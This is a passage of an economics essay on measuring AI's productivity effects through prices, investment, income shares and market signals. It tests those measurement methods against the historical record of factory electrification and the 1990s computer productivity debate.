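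Market-value estimates for AI are too imprecise to help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Daniel Rock in which each dollar of engineers' pay was associated with $11.90 of market value. The standard error was $4.93, so the result is consistent with anything from about $2 to $22. The estimate also covers engineers in general, not just those who work on AI.

The spending estimates, however, limit how large a gain the J-curve can hide. American investment in organisational capital is about 5.5% of GDP (35.1% of 15.6%). To hide the whole gain that workers report, uncounted spending on AI would have to reach 1.2% of output after four years, more than a fifth of that investment. Such a large share is unlikely because about two thirds of the firms using AI have changed nothing about their business to use it.

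If AI accounts for a tenth of organisational investment instead, the uncounted spending is about 0.55% of GDP. Building up to that level over four years would have lowered measured growth by about 0.14 percentage points a year, a little under half of the 0.3 points estimated from workers' reports. The one-tenth share is a guess, and the total leaves out the hours that ordinary employees spend learning the tools, so the uncounted amount could be larger.

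## Reading prices and investment as early signals

Intangible capital appears in the statistics late, if at all. Prices and investment change sooner because the companies that produce a technology build capacity and cut prices before their customers have reorganised around it. These signals come mostly from sellers, so they are better evidence of what the technology could do and what its makers expect than of what users have gained.

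### Income shares and rental prices

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, preliminary draft, April 2026) divides the economy into a sector that produces AI capital (software, trained models, data and computing power) and a sector that uses it. The paper tracks diffusion through the share of income that goes to the owners of AI capital and through the rental price, which is the cost of using one unit of AI capital for a year.

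If firms choose the cheapest mix of AI capital and labour, the two quantities are related as follows:

ln(s_K / s_L) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(w / r)

Here s_K and s_L are the income shares of AI capital and labour, w is the wage and r is the rental price of AI capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms increase AI capital per hour of labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the rental price. Suppose the rental price halves while wages stay the same.

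| Elasticity σ | AI capital per hour of labour | Income of AI capital relative to labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |

Firms use more AI as its price falls, whether σ is above, equal to, or below one. If σ is above one, use grows enough that AI's share of income rises despite the lower price. If σ is below one, the share falls even though use grows, so an analyst who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that firms were using less AI.

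Bontadini and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) from nine industries in twelve countries. They found 0.54 between capital and labour and 0.39 between software and all other inputs, and their estimates with more inputs were also below one. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) found 0.89 between AI capital and a combination of skilled labour and equipment. Neither result comes from data on generative AI, because Bontadini and colleagues' data end in 2019 and Luduvice and Pinheiro used ordinary computers as a stand-in for AI capital. The elasticity could rise above one if AI takes over work that now needs human judgement.

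With σ below one, cheaper AI should lower AI capital's share of income, yet the share going to American software capital has risen sharply since 2017. One possible reason is that firms have given AI tasks that people used to do, which changes the formula's constant. Monopoly profits among producers would also raise the share. Bontadini and colleagues found that most of the rise occurred in the industries that make software, with only a modest increase elsewhere, so the rise is weak evidence of diffusion to users.

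### The falling price of AI

The owner of a machine has to charge enough rent to cover a return on the money, wear, and the fall in the machine's value as newer ones get cheaper:

rental price = purchase price × (required return + wear + yearly fall in purchase price)

A server's annual rent has to cover its owner's required return, wear, and the yearly fall in the price of equivalent new servers. The draft by Bontadini and colleagues subtracts the price decline, but their own definitions imply adding it. Suppose a server costs $100,000, its owner needs a 10% return, wear takes 15% of its value a year, and equivalent new servers get 25% cheaper every year. The rent is then 50% of the purchase price, or $50,000. A year later, an equivalent new server costs $75,000 and rents for $37,500. The rent falls at the same rate as the purchase price, so the price of AI services can show how fast the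 capital behind them is getting cheaper.

Bontadini and colleagues built a price index from 21 leading AI models released between March 2023 and March 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. GPT-4 cost $45 per million tokens at launch. List prices fell by an average of 24.5% a year. When each price is divided by the model's score on a set of benchmarks, the fall is 38.5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 56%.

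The adjustment is crude because the benchmark score has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the gaps between models unchanged but roughly halve the adjustment. The result also depends on what the index holds constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (a fall of about 36% a year) and every 1.10 years for the cheapest tier (about 47% a year). Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold in about two years, or at least 70% a year.

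These figures suit different users. The price falls slowly for a firm that always buys the best model, and very quickly for one that needs only the performance of a 2023 model. The second price matters more for the adoption rate, because it determines when AI becomes worthwhile for firms that would gain only a little from using it.

In 2026 some prices moved the other way. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the cost of renting Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, had risen by 40% because demand had outrun supply. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that American prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades. The diagnostic assumes that supply keeps up with demand. During a shortage, a rising rental price can signal that use is spreading quickly.

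Ramp's customers paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from March, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The drop came partly from price cuts and partly from customers switching to cheaper models. A firm that uses only a $2 model and moves half its tokens to a 40-cent one cuts its average price by 40%, even if neither model's price changes. An index of the rental price should therefore track the price of fixed models or of a fixed level of performance, not average spending per token.

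### Capital hidden in cloud subscriptions

National accounts treat fees for rented AI as current purchases, like electricity. Suppose an insurer earns $150 million in revenue and pays $5 million a year for an AI service. The table compares its accounts, in millions of dollars, with those of an otherwise identical insurer that owns its AI system, which earns the same $5 million.

| | Rents AI | Owns AI |
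|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 150 | 150 |
| Purchased inputs | 50 | 45 |
| Value added | 100 | 105 |
| Wages | 70 | 70 |
| Capital income | 30 | 35 |
| Capital income from AI | 0 | 5 |

The two firms do the same work with the same technology, but the one that rents appears to have no AI capital and to produce 5% less per worker. Its $5 million appears in the AI provider's accounts instead. The national total is about right, but AI providers seem to use more AI capital than they actually do, and their customers seem to use less.

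When Bontadini and colleagues reassigned cloud payments to the industries that paid them, the income share of digital capital outside the software industry rose appreciably. They could not separate AI from ordinary storage and computing, so the correction does not isolate AI use.

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, fixes part of the problem. A software licence of a year or more now counts as the user's investment, as does a long contract for dedicated cloud hardware if the user bears the risk of operating it. Pay-per-use access to a model, which is how most firms buy AI, still counts as a current purchase.

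### Public data on the build-out

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note from July, lists public series that track AI investment as it happens. Each series leaves something out or includes something unrelated.

| Series | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in large technology companies' filings | Data centres, land, servers and networks | Includes spending unrelated to AI and can miss leased data centres |
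| Data-centre construction (Census Bureau) | Buildings, before companies fill them | Excludes the servers, which are worth more |
| Investment in computers and related equipment (Bureau of Economic Analysis) | Servers and other hardware | Includes ordinary office computers |
| Semiconductor production (Federal Reserve) | Output of American chip factories | Excludes imported chips |
| Korean export prices for memory chips | Cost of a scarce component | Covers only one input |

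One way to estimate AI investment is to extend the pre-2023 trend in computer investment and attribute everything above it to AI. This estimate gets less reliable every year because other changes also push investment away from the old trend. Soto and colleagues suggest comparing the series with each other. If capital spending keeps rising while construction levels off, companies may have run short of supplies or may be moving their money into software.

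Investment counts in GDP as soon as a company builds a data centre, whether or not anyone uses it. But much of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to GDP. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that AI investment contributed substantially to third-quarter growth, but more modestly after subtracting imports. This contribution comes from building the technology, so it does not belong in an estimate of what its users have gained.

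### Inferring the expected boom from investment

Companies invest because they expect a return, so their spending reflects their forecasts. Wachter and Wachter (2026) collect capital spending data for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
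| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The ratios are approximate because the spending is worldwide and includes things like Amazon's warehouses. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year and that investors require a 15% return, so it must earn 40% of its value a year. At those rates, the five companies would own about $2.2 trillion of capital by the end of 2027 and would need to earn about $865 billion a year from it, about $600 billion more than in 2022. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and services at $72 billion in 2025.

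Wachter and Wachter turn the spending into an expected rise in productivity. In their model, the amount of capital a sector wants is proportional to its productivity, so companies that want 2.7 times as much capital must expect 2.7 times the productivity. If m is that multiple, the companies close the gap in the first year and then replace what wears out for three more years:

total investment = K₀ × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × m)

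The starting capital, K₀, is $620 billion, the amount that $155 billion a year would just maintain. Investment over 2024–2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives m = 2.7.

The AI sector made up only about 3% of output before the boom, so this multiple raises GDP by about 5% by 2030. Wachter and Wachter call this the moderate scenario. They also assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. One more boom raises the gain to 20%, and two raise it to 58%. Only the 5% estimate comes from investment data, because the 50% chance is an assumption meant to represent maximum uncertainty.

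Even the 5% depends on how the model combines the two sectors. It adds AI output to the rest of GDP at an unchanged price, so AI's share of the economy grows with its productivity. The elasticities below one in the other two studies suggest that as AI becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than its use grows, which would make the gain in GDP smaller. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this possibility but account for it only through their uncertainty about whether further booms occur.

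### Whether firms forecast well

The calculation measures the gain that managers expect, which equals the true gain only if they are right on average. There is reason to doubt this, because the model assumes that companies gave the boom almost no chance before 2024, which fits their flat spending in 2022 and 2023. For the calculation to be accurate, the same companies that failed to foresee the boom must judge its size correctly within a few years.

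Companies investing in a technology may all be too optimistic at once, as telecommunications companies were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that AI is already a bubble near its peak, citing cash shortages at AI companies, a growing price war and strained private lending. The falling token prices in Ramp's data are consistent with a price war, but prices would also fall if AI were getting cheaper to produce.

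Companies can also overinvest without misjudging the technology. If one company will take most of the market, each competitor may build as if it will be the winner, and together they build too much. Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it were the only one to survive. The implied multiple was 2.0 for Amazon, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's small starting base inflates its figure, but the spread is still too wide for the five companies to be acting on the same productivity forecast.

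The spending data are uncertain as well. No company has published a formal forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's $1,090 billion from contracts and capacity plans. If spending stayed at the 2026 level, the multiple would be 2.4. They also treat dollar spending as real investment, although part of the increase reflects higher chip prices rather than extra capacity. But most of the spending comes late in the period, so what it buys will have had little time to wear out. Adding up the spending year by year with 25% depreciation gives a multiple of 3.5.

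Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* calls investment a good measure of AI companies' beliefs, though it notes that its result depends on assumptions about market power and the probability of booms. A belief backed by hundreds of billions of dollars is stronger evidence than a survey answer. But these companies sell AI, so their spending is a poor guide to how quickly insurers or hospitals will reorganise to use it.

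### What financial markets imply

Wachter and Wachter also use share prices to estimate how often investors expect booms after 2030. They start from a required real return of about 8% on American shares. Dividends provide about 1 point of that, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A boom raises productivity by 169%, so a 4% chance of one each year gives roughly that expected growth (0.04 × 1.69 = 6.8%).

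This estimate attributes all dividend growth to AI. If ordinary growth supplied 2 of the 7 points, the yearly chance of a boom would be 3%. The dividend figure also omits the cash that American companies return by buying back shares, so investors probably expect less growth than 7%. The 8% includes an assumed 5-point premium for the risk of holding shares.

Interest rates are a second market signal, since they tend to rise when people expect lasting growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the size of the rise depends on people's risk aversion. At the level they use for their headline results, the safe interest rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points in the moderate scenario and about 0.5 points if AI comes to dominate the economy. At the lowest level they consider, the second figure is almost 2 points. These figures understate the effect because they leave out the gradual rise in consumption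 after a boom. Baker reports that the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose by about a point over the year to October 2026. Most commentators attribute this mainly to AI spending, but Baker suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. The model can produce a one-point rise, but also much smaller and larger ones, so the size of the boom investors expect can't be inferred from the yield.

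Share prices can also indicate where investors expect AI to matter. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026) find in *AI Premium* that shares exposed to AI earn an extra return, not only in technology companies but also in consumer-facing and capital-heavy ones. They find no such return in China or other emerging markets. An extra return can be compensation for risk, so it does not prove that investors expect these companies to gain.

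### Producers' spending and users' uptake

Producers are spending heavily on AI, but most users still use it lightly. In 2025, worldwide sales of AI chips came to about $180 billion, two and a half times the revenue from AI software and services. Bonney and colleagues found that, among American firms whose workers used AI, 65% used it for three tasks or fewer.

Users' spending is also concentrated. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. They spend about $7,200 per employee a month, and cut that spending by nearly 10% in August 2026. Revenue this concentrated can grow quickly without AI spreading to many more companies, and it can fall if a few firms cut back.

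Revenue is still a useful check on the producers' forecast. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion within about a quarter. If users' payments keep growing towards the extra $600 billion a year that the spending requires, the producers' forecast will look sound. If they level off far below that while data centres keep opening, the investment will have been a poor forecast of AI's effect.

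## Checking the methods against electricity

Nobody knows yet how large AI's final effect will be, but economists have a fair idea of what electricity did for American factories and when. An analyst can therefore test each method by applying it to the figures for 1899, 1909 and 1919, without later data, and comparing the estimates with what economists now believe happened.

### From shafts to a motor on every machine

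For most of the nineteenth century, a factory had one large engine, driven by steam or falling water. The engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this arrangement put machines in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work, and kept all the shafting turning all day, however few machines were running. It also reports that one broken shaft could stop a whole room, and that turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

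Manufacturers probably began using electric motors in 1883, and at first they put a motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor stayed the same.

From the 1890s, more factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops. A manager could stop one shop while the others kept running, and could put machines that did related work in the same department. Factories that switched typically used 20% to 25% less coal.

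Unit drive put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Engineers therefore argued for decades about whether it was worth the cost. The U.S. Government Printing Office tested both systems on 13 presses. With separate motors, the presses used 12% less electricity per impression when all of them were running and over 40% less when only five were.

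The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Firms could now place machines in the order of the work and use overhead cranes to move material where the belts had been. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, adds that firms no longer had to stack floors to keep the shafts short, so they could build cheaper single-storey factories. They could also service one section without shutting the whole plant. By 1901 manufacturers were reporting 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers.

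Unit drive became the most common system only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. Few manufacturers wanted to scrap shafts that still worked. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used, so Devine dated the change from engineering journals and textbooks.

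### The figures by decade

The table uses the horsepower and productivity series from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The last column combines Devine's figures for output per hour and output per unit of capital, weighted two thirds and one third.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Share of motor capacity using purchased power | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) | Manufacturing TFP growth, previous ten years (% a year) |
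|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | no data | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 37% | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 36% | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 57% | 11.5 | 0.1 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 64% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put manufacturing TFP growth at 0.7% a year in 1889–1909, 5.3% in 1919–29 and 2% in 1929–37.

Homes followed a similar path. In 1899, 3% had electric light. The government's *Historical Statistics of the United States* puts the share with electric service at about 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1930. By 1940, 78.7% of occupied homes had electric lights, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

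In 1891, electricity commonly cost about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was already cheaper for small users than running a small steam engine, though not cheaper than running a large one. David and Wright report that utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, as large power stations and regional networks replaced generators inside factories. Some utilities also helped manufacturers adopt electricity. Detroit Edison, for example, announced in 1905 that it would lend them motors and do the engineering work for free.

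### How much had arrived by 1919

Judging the methods requires knowing how much of electricity's effect factories had obtained by each date. David compared industries and found that productivity growth sped up more in the 1920s in those that installed more motor capacity. Annual TFP growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in 1919–29 than in 1909–19, and the growth in motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of that increase. An extra 2.5 points of growth a year for ten years makes TFP 28% higher.

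The effect before 1919 was much smaller, because manufacturing TFP rose by only about 4% between 1899 and 1919. If electricity caused all of that rise, its total effect by 1929 was about 34%, and 10% of that effect had arrived by 1909 and 13% by 1919. If it caused none of the rise, the share in both years was zero. The true share in 1919 could be higher than 13% if something else was holding productivity down before then, or lower because the calculation leaves out any effect after 1929.

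### The adoption curve

A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three equally spaced observations determine it exactly. The table shows the curve fitted to the latest three figures that each analyst would have had. The electric share eventually settled at about 86.5%, and it was within half a point of that level in both 1939 and 1954.

| Analyst in | Latest electric share | Fitted ceiling | Share of final adoption, by the fit | Actual share of final adoption |
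|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.7% | 31% | 79% | 29% |
| 1920 | 53.1% | 64% | 83% | 61% |
| 1930 | 78.4% | 96% | 81% | 91% |

No matter when the analyst fitted the curve, adoption appeared to be about four fifths complete. The 1910 fit gives an electric share of 31% for 1919, but the actual share was 53%. Motors had spread very fast from almost nothing in the 1890s, so their percentage growth was bound to slow, and in the fitted curve that slowdown implies a nearby ceiling. In 1900 there were only two usable observations, and a curve through them with an assumed ceiling of 100% gives 48% for 1909, almost twice the true figure.

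An analyst who took the ceiling from engineers would have made better estimates. By 1904 most engineers expected individual motors to take over nearly all large tools. A ceiling of 100% gives estimates of 5%, 25% and 53% of final adoption for the three dates, when the actual shares were 6%, 29% and 61%. A curve with that ceiling through the 1909 and 1919 figures gives 80% for 1929, when the actual figure was 78%.

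An analyst at the time would have had worse data than these figures, because Devine's horsepower series comes from estimates that a historian made in the 1960s. The figures also measure the capacity of motors, not the work they did. Unit drive needs several times as much capacity for the same work, so some of the rise in the 1920s came from the switch to it.

Even a perfect adoption curve would have greatly overstated the share of the final productivity gain that had been realised. In 1919, factories had reached 61% of final adoption but at most about 13% of the final gain in productivity.

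### The saving on coal

An analyst working from the bottom up would probably have started with the fuel bill. Devine puts energy at 0.5% to 3% of the total cost of production. If electric drive saves 20% to 25% of that, it cuts total costs by 0.1% to 0.75%. The other obvious source was manufacturers' reports of 20% to 30% more output. The table shows both gains multiplied by the electric share in 1919 and by its final level.

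| Estimate | Effect by 1919 | Final effect | Realised share in 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on coal | up to 0.4% | up to 0.65% | 61% |
| Output gains that manufacturers reported | 11% to 16% | 17% to 26% | 61% |
| Outcome | 0% to 4% | 28% to 34% | 0% to 13% |

The coal estimate is about right for 1919, when most motors did little more than save coal, but its estimate of the final effect is more than forty times too small. Part of the gap arises because the saving is measured against total costs, which include materials, while TFP here covers only labour and capital. Materials were more than half of manufacturers' costs, so the saving might be two or three times larger on the same basis, but it would still be more than ten times too small.

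The manufacturers' reports, which an analyst could have read in 1901, come close to the final effect. This is partly luck, because the reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings and the firms that electrified first were those with the most to gain. The reports also gave no indication of when the effect would arrive. Applying the reported gain to every electrified factory in 1919 overstates the effect at that date by a factor of at least two and a half, because most of those factories had not reorganised.

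*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) calls this mistake "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness. An observer sees the distant future clearly but misses the obstacles just ahead.

Both bottom-up estimates give a realised share of 61%, the same as the adoption curve, because each assumes that every electrified factory gains equally at every date. They leave out complementary investment. If the realised share was 13% or less, electrified factories in 1919 were getting, on average, no more than about a fifth of their eventual gain.

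### The productivity trend

As the electric share rose from 5% to 53%, manufacturing TFP growth fell from 0.6% a year to 0.1%. An analyst in 1920 who looked only at productivity would have concluded, almost correctly, that electricity had done nothing for it so far. But extrapolating from that record would have produced a terrible forecast. TFP rose by about two thirds over the next decade, whereas growth of 0.1% a year would have raised it by only 1%.

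An analyst in 1925 also could not have tested the TFP figures for a change in trend, even though the surge was easily large enough for such a test to detect, because the figures are based on estimates that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite electrification as an earlier case of the delay behind the J-curve, since factories took a generation to find the right layout. The data fit the J-curve only loosely. Firms that added motors to existing shafts often kept the old engines as idle capacity, which raised measured capital without raising output. But output per unit of capital had already fallen by 30% between 1879 and 1899, when factories had few motors. The idle engines were also wasted capital that statisticians counted, whereas the J-curve concerns useful investment that they leave out. When factories reorganised in the 1920s, measured productivity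 surged at once.

A count of the old equipment would have been a better guide in 1920. The steam power driving factory machines directly had barely fallen since 1909, from 12.0 million to 11.5 million horsepower, so factories had mostly added motors without dismantling the old system. That steam capacity fell by 40% over the next ten years, as productivity surged. Data on electricity supply would also have given some warning. The share of motor capacity that ran on purchased power rose from 36% to 57% between 1909 and 1919, and real electricity rates began falling several years before productivity rose.

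### How much of the surge was electricity

David and Wright put electrification at the centre of the 1920s productivity surge but reject a purely technological explanation. They do find signs of a common cause. TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and industries that electrified more got more output from their capital, a link that strengthened during the decade.

The labour market also changed. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and kept workers longer. Electrified plants made steady workers more valuable, since one mistake could disrupt a continuous flow of production. If cheap power and expensive labour each increased the effect of the other, their effects can't be separated exactly, and the half that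 David attributes to motors is a correlation rather than a measured contribution. Booming demand could also produce that correlation, because it leads an industry to build new plants, which are both electric and efficient. Comparisons between industries that use AI to different degrees have the same weakness.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, compares individual plants in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, which gets closer to cause and effect. Plants that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Average wages rose too, though the effects on workers were mixed. Well-run plants may have electrified sooner, but the comparison does not depend on changes that affected a whole industry.

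Britain had much the same technology but gained less from it. Its factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, and output per unit of capital rose in every manufacturing group. Yet manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9% a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of high wages and could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline. An estimate of the final effect based on American experience would therefore have been far too high for Britain.

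The economic historians Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity bonus of the kind that theories of general-purpose technologies predict. They see the American 1920s as an exception. Their finding weakens any rule about how large a payoff follows a given level of adoption, though the gains may have been real where other conditions were right.

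Alexander Field disputed the timing in 2003, arguing that 1929–41 were the most technologically progressive years of the century, with TFP in the private nonfarm economy growing by about 2.3% a year, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s. Growth in manufacturing slowed in the 1930s, so his case rests on gains that had spread to transport, utilities and distribution. Some of those gains probably came from electricity, but many came from roads, trucks and industrial research.

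Devine's figures also suggest that electrification continued after 1929. Power capacity per unit of capital, which rises as firms put a motor on each machine, grew by 36% between 1929 and 1937, although about half of that growth came from the capital stock shrinking during the Depression. If the effect was still growing in the 1930s, less than 13% of it had occurred by 1919.

Jovanovic and Rousseau, who end the electric era around 1930, find that productivity slowed more in the computer era than in the electric one. Their end date works for electricity's adoption but is probably too early for the end of its effect on productivity, if Field is even partly right.

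### Steam, and what depended on rebuilding

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that it added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830, some sixty years after James Watt's patent. The contribution rose to about 0.2 points in 1830–50 and 0.4 points in 1850–70, once high-pressure engines that burned less coal had made steam power much cheaper. Factories did not have to reorganise to use it. Devine notes that American manufacturers who moved from water to steam kept the same shafts and belts, and chose steam for reasons of location, reliability and direct cost. A technology can therefore take decades to raise productivity simply because it stays expensive, and for steam a fall in the price of power was a good signal of later gains.

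For electricity, the length of the delay depended on buildings. A mill with sound walls and working shafts could last for decades, and its owner had little reason to replace it early. The first well-designed electric factories appeared in industries that were growing fast enough to need new plants, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment. Other industries did not switch until their old buildings wore out and the investment boom of the 1920s arrived. A technology that needs no new buildings could produce gains sooner, so the twenty years between the manufacturers' reports of 1901 and the surge are a poor guide to other technologies. Counting old equipment also works only where the old system consists of machines that can be counted.

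Other errors were not specific to buildings. Early fits also put the ceiling too low for other technologies. An estimate that counts only the savings on the task a technology takes over, as the coal-saving estimate did, will miss what users gain by reorganising, whether they change the layout of a building or people's jobs.

David saw one reason why reorganising offices might take longer than rebuilding factories. Buildings and engines wear out, so their owners eventually have to choose replacements, but a firm can keep using its records and procedures indefinitely.

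## Checking the methods against computers

Historians assembled most of the figures for electricity decades after it spread. Economists published estimates for computers while they were still spreading, so their conclusions can be tested against what happened next.

### Solow's remark and David's reply

American productivity growth fell sharply after 1973. According to official figures in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998), labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year afterwards, while TFP growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. Firms were buying computers in large numbers at the time, and in July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

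The sentence that gave the Solow paradox its name is an aside in a book review, Solow (1987), *We'd Better Watch Out*. The book, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, described a revolution in factory automation. Cohen and Zysman wrote that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because the gains would depend on how well firms used the machines. Solow called this a cop-out and pointed out that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan.

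Solow did not estimate how much computers had contributed. Comparing growth with its earlier trend showed that computers had not ended the slowdown, but growth might have been even slower without them. Triplett quotes Griliches, who had studied hybrid corn, as saying that the slowdown was a problem but "not a computer problem".

In 1990 Paul David argued that factories had taken about forty years to benefit from electric motors, and that offices might need as long to reorganise around computers. The revival in productivity growth that he expected began about five years later. But his analogy didn't specify when the gain would come or how large it would be, so weak growth in any one year of the early 1990s could not have counted against it. In January 2000 David still held this view and described himself as a cautious optimist. He also warned that a revival was not guaranteed, because firms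 could waste a lot of money on methods they later abandoned.

### Too small to matter in 1994

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, used growth accounting instead of arguing about history. Computing equipment was about 2% of the capital stock, so even very fast growth in computers added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got a similar result in 1995.

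Triplett describes two ways in which Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel tested the result. They widened the definition to include other information equipment, software and the staff who worked with computers, and the contribution remained small. They also assumed that computers earned a higher return than other capital, which raised the contribution of computing equipment to 0.3 or 0.4 points. They concluded that expectations had been unrealistic and that there was no puzzle.

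The sum depends on price indexes that adjust for quality, so that a computer with twice the power counts as more capital. Critics said these indexes fell too fast, since people typed letters no faster on more powerful machines. Triplett replied that buyers had paid for the extra capacity whether or not they used it, and that statisticians in other countries found similar price falls. If the critics were right, computer capital had grown more slowly than the statistics showed, and its contribution was even smaller.

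Triplett himself objected that the calculation explains why computers, as an input, added little to output growth, but not why TFP growth had collapsed, which is probably what Solow meant.

### Evidence from firms and industries

Data on individual companies gave early evidence of a payoff from computers, before the national figures improved. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1994), in *Computers and Economic Growth*, studied 367 large firms between 1988 and 1992 and found that computers earned higher returns than other capital and added about 1% a year to growth, several times the national estimate. However, large firms were probably heavier users of computers than the average business, and successful firms may have bought more of them. The excess returns may also have reflected spending on training and reorganisation that the accounts left out.

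According to Triplett, Stiroh compared industries in 1998 and found that those using computers more intensively had higher labour productivity, because computers had replaced other inputs, but not higher TFP. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also compared computer-intensive industries with others and found an effect that the national totals did not show.

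### What the Federal Reserve inferred

In December 1995 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that the gains from technology should be visible in the productivity data but were difficult to find there. He thought the main reason was that the data were "lousy". In July 1996 he told Congress that the country was living through a rare, perhaps once-in-a-century, change.

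*How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2012) traces how the Fed's rate-setters reached this view. They first heard stories from companies, then came to distrust the data and forecasts, and finally saw revised figures. *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) reports that the first national figures showed little productivity gain, and that the conflict with the companies' stories was a major topic of debate at the Fed.

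Greenspan was right years before the data showed it. But he could have made the same argument in 1988, when distrusting weak figures would have led to the wrong conclusion about the next few years. Of his evidence, only the companies' stories could have distinguished 1995 from 1988. Anderson and Kliesen (2010), in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth*, quote a Fed policymaker's later statement that an improving trend "was apparent from 1995 forward" and allowed easier monetary policy, but the statistics published at the time did not show that trend.

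### How the official figures changed

David used figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in May 1998. They showed labour productivity growing by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, half a percentage point slower than in 1972–88, and TFP growing by 0.11% a year. More than two years after the revival began, the official figures still suggested that the slowdown was getting worse.

Estimates for individual quarters also changed a lot. The Bureau first reported productivity growth of 0.7% for the second quarter of 1997 and then raised the figure to 2.7%, according to Left Business Observer's *Where's the payoff?* (1997).

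A larger change came in October 1999, when the government revised its national accounts to count software as investment. Using the new accounts, Oliner and Sichel (2000) estimated in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that labour productivity grew 1.6% a year in 1991–95 and 2.7% a year in 1996–99. The first figure is nearly twice the 0.83% that David had cited. David's figure covers a period that only partly overlaps 1991–95, but much of the difference probably comes from the revision.

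Even then the data were inconsistent. Output measured by income had grown about half a percentage point a year faster since 1995 than output measured by spending. Oliner and Sichel used the spending figures because nobody knew the correct adjustment.

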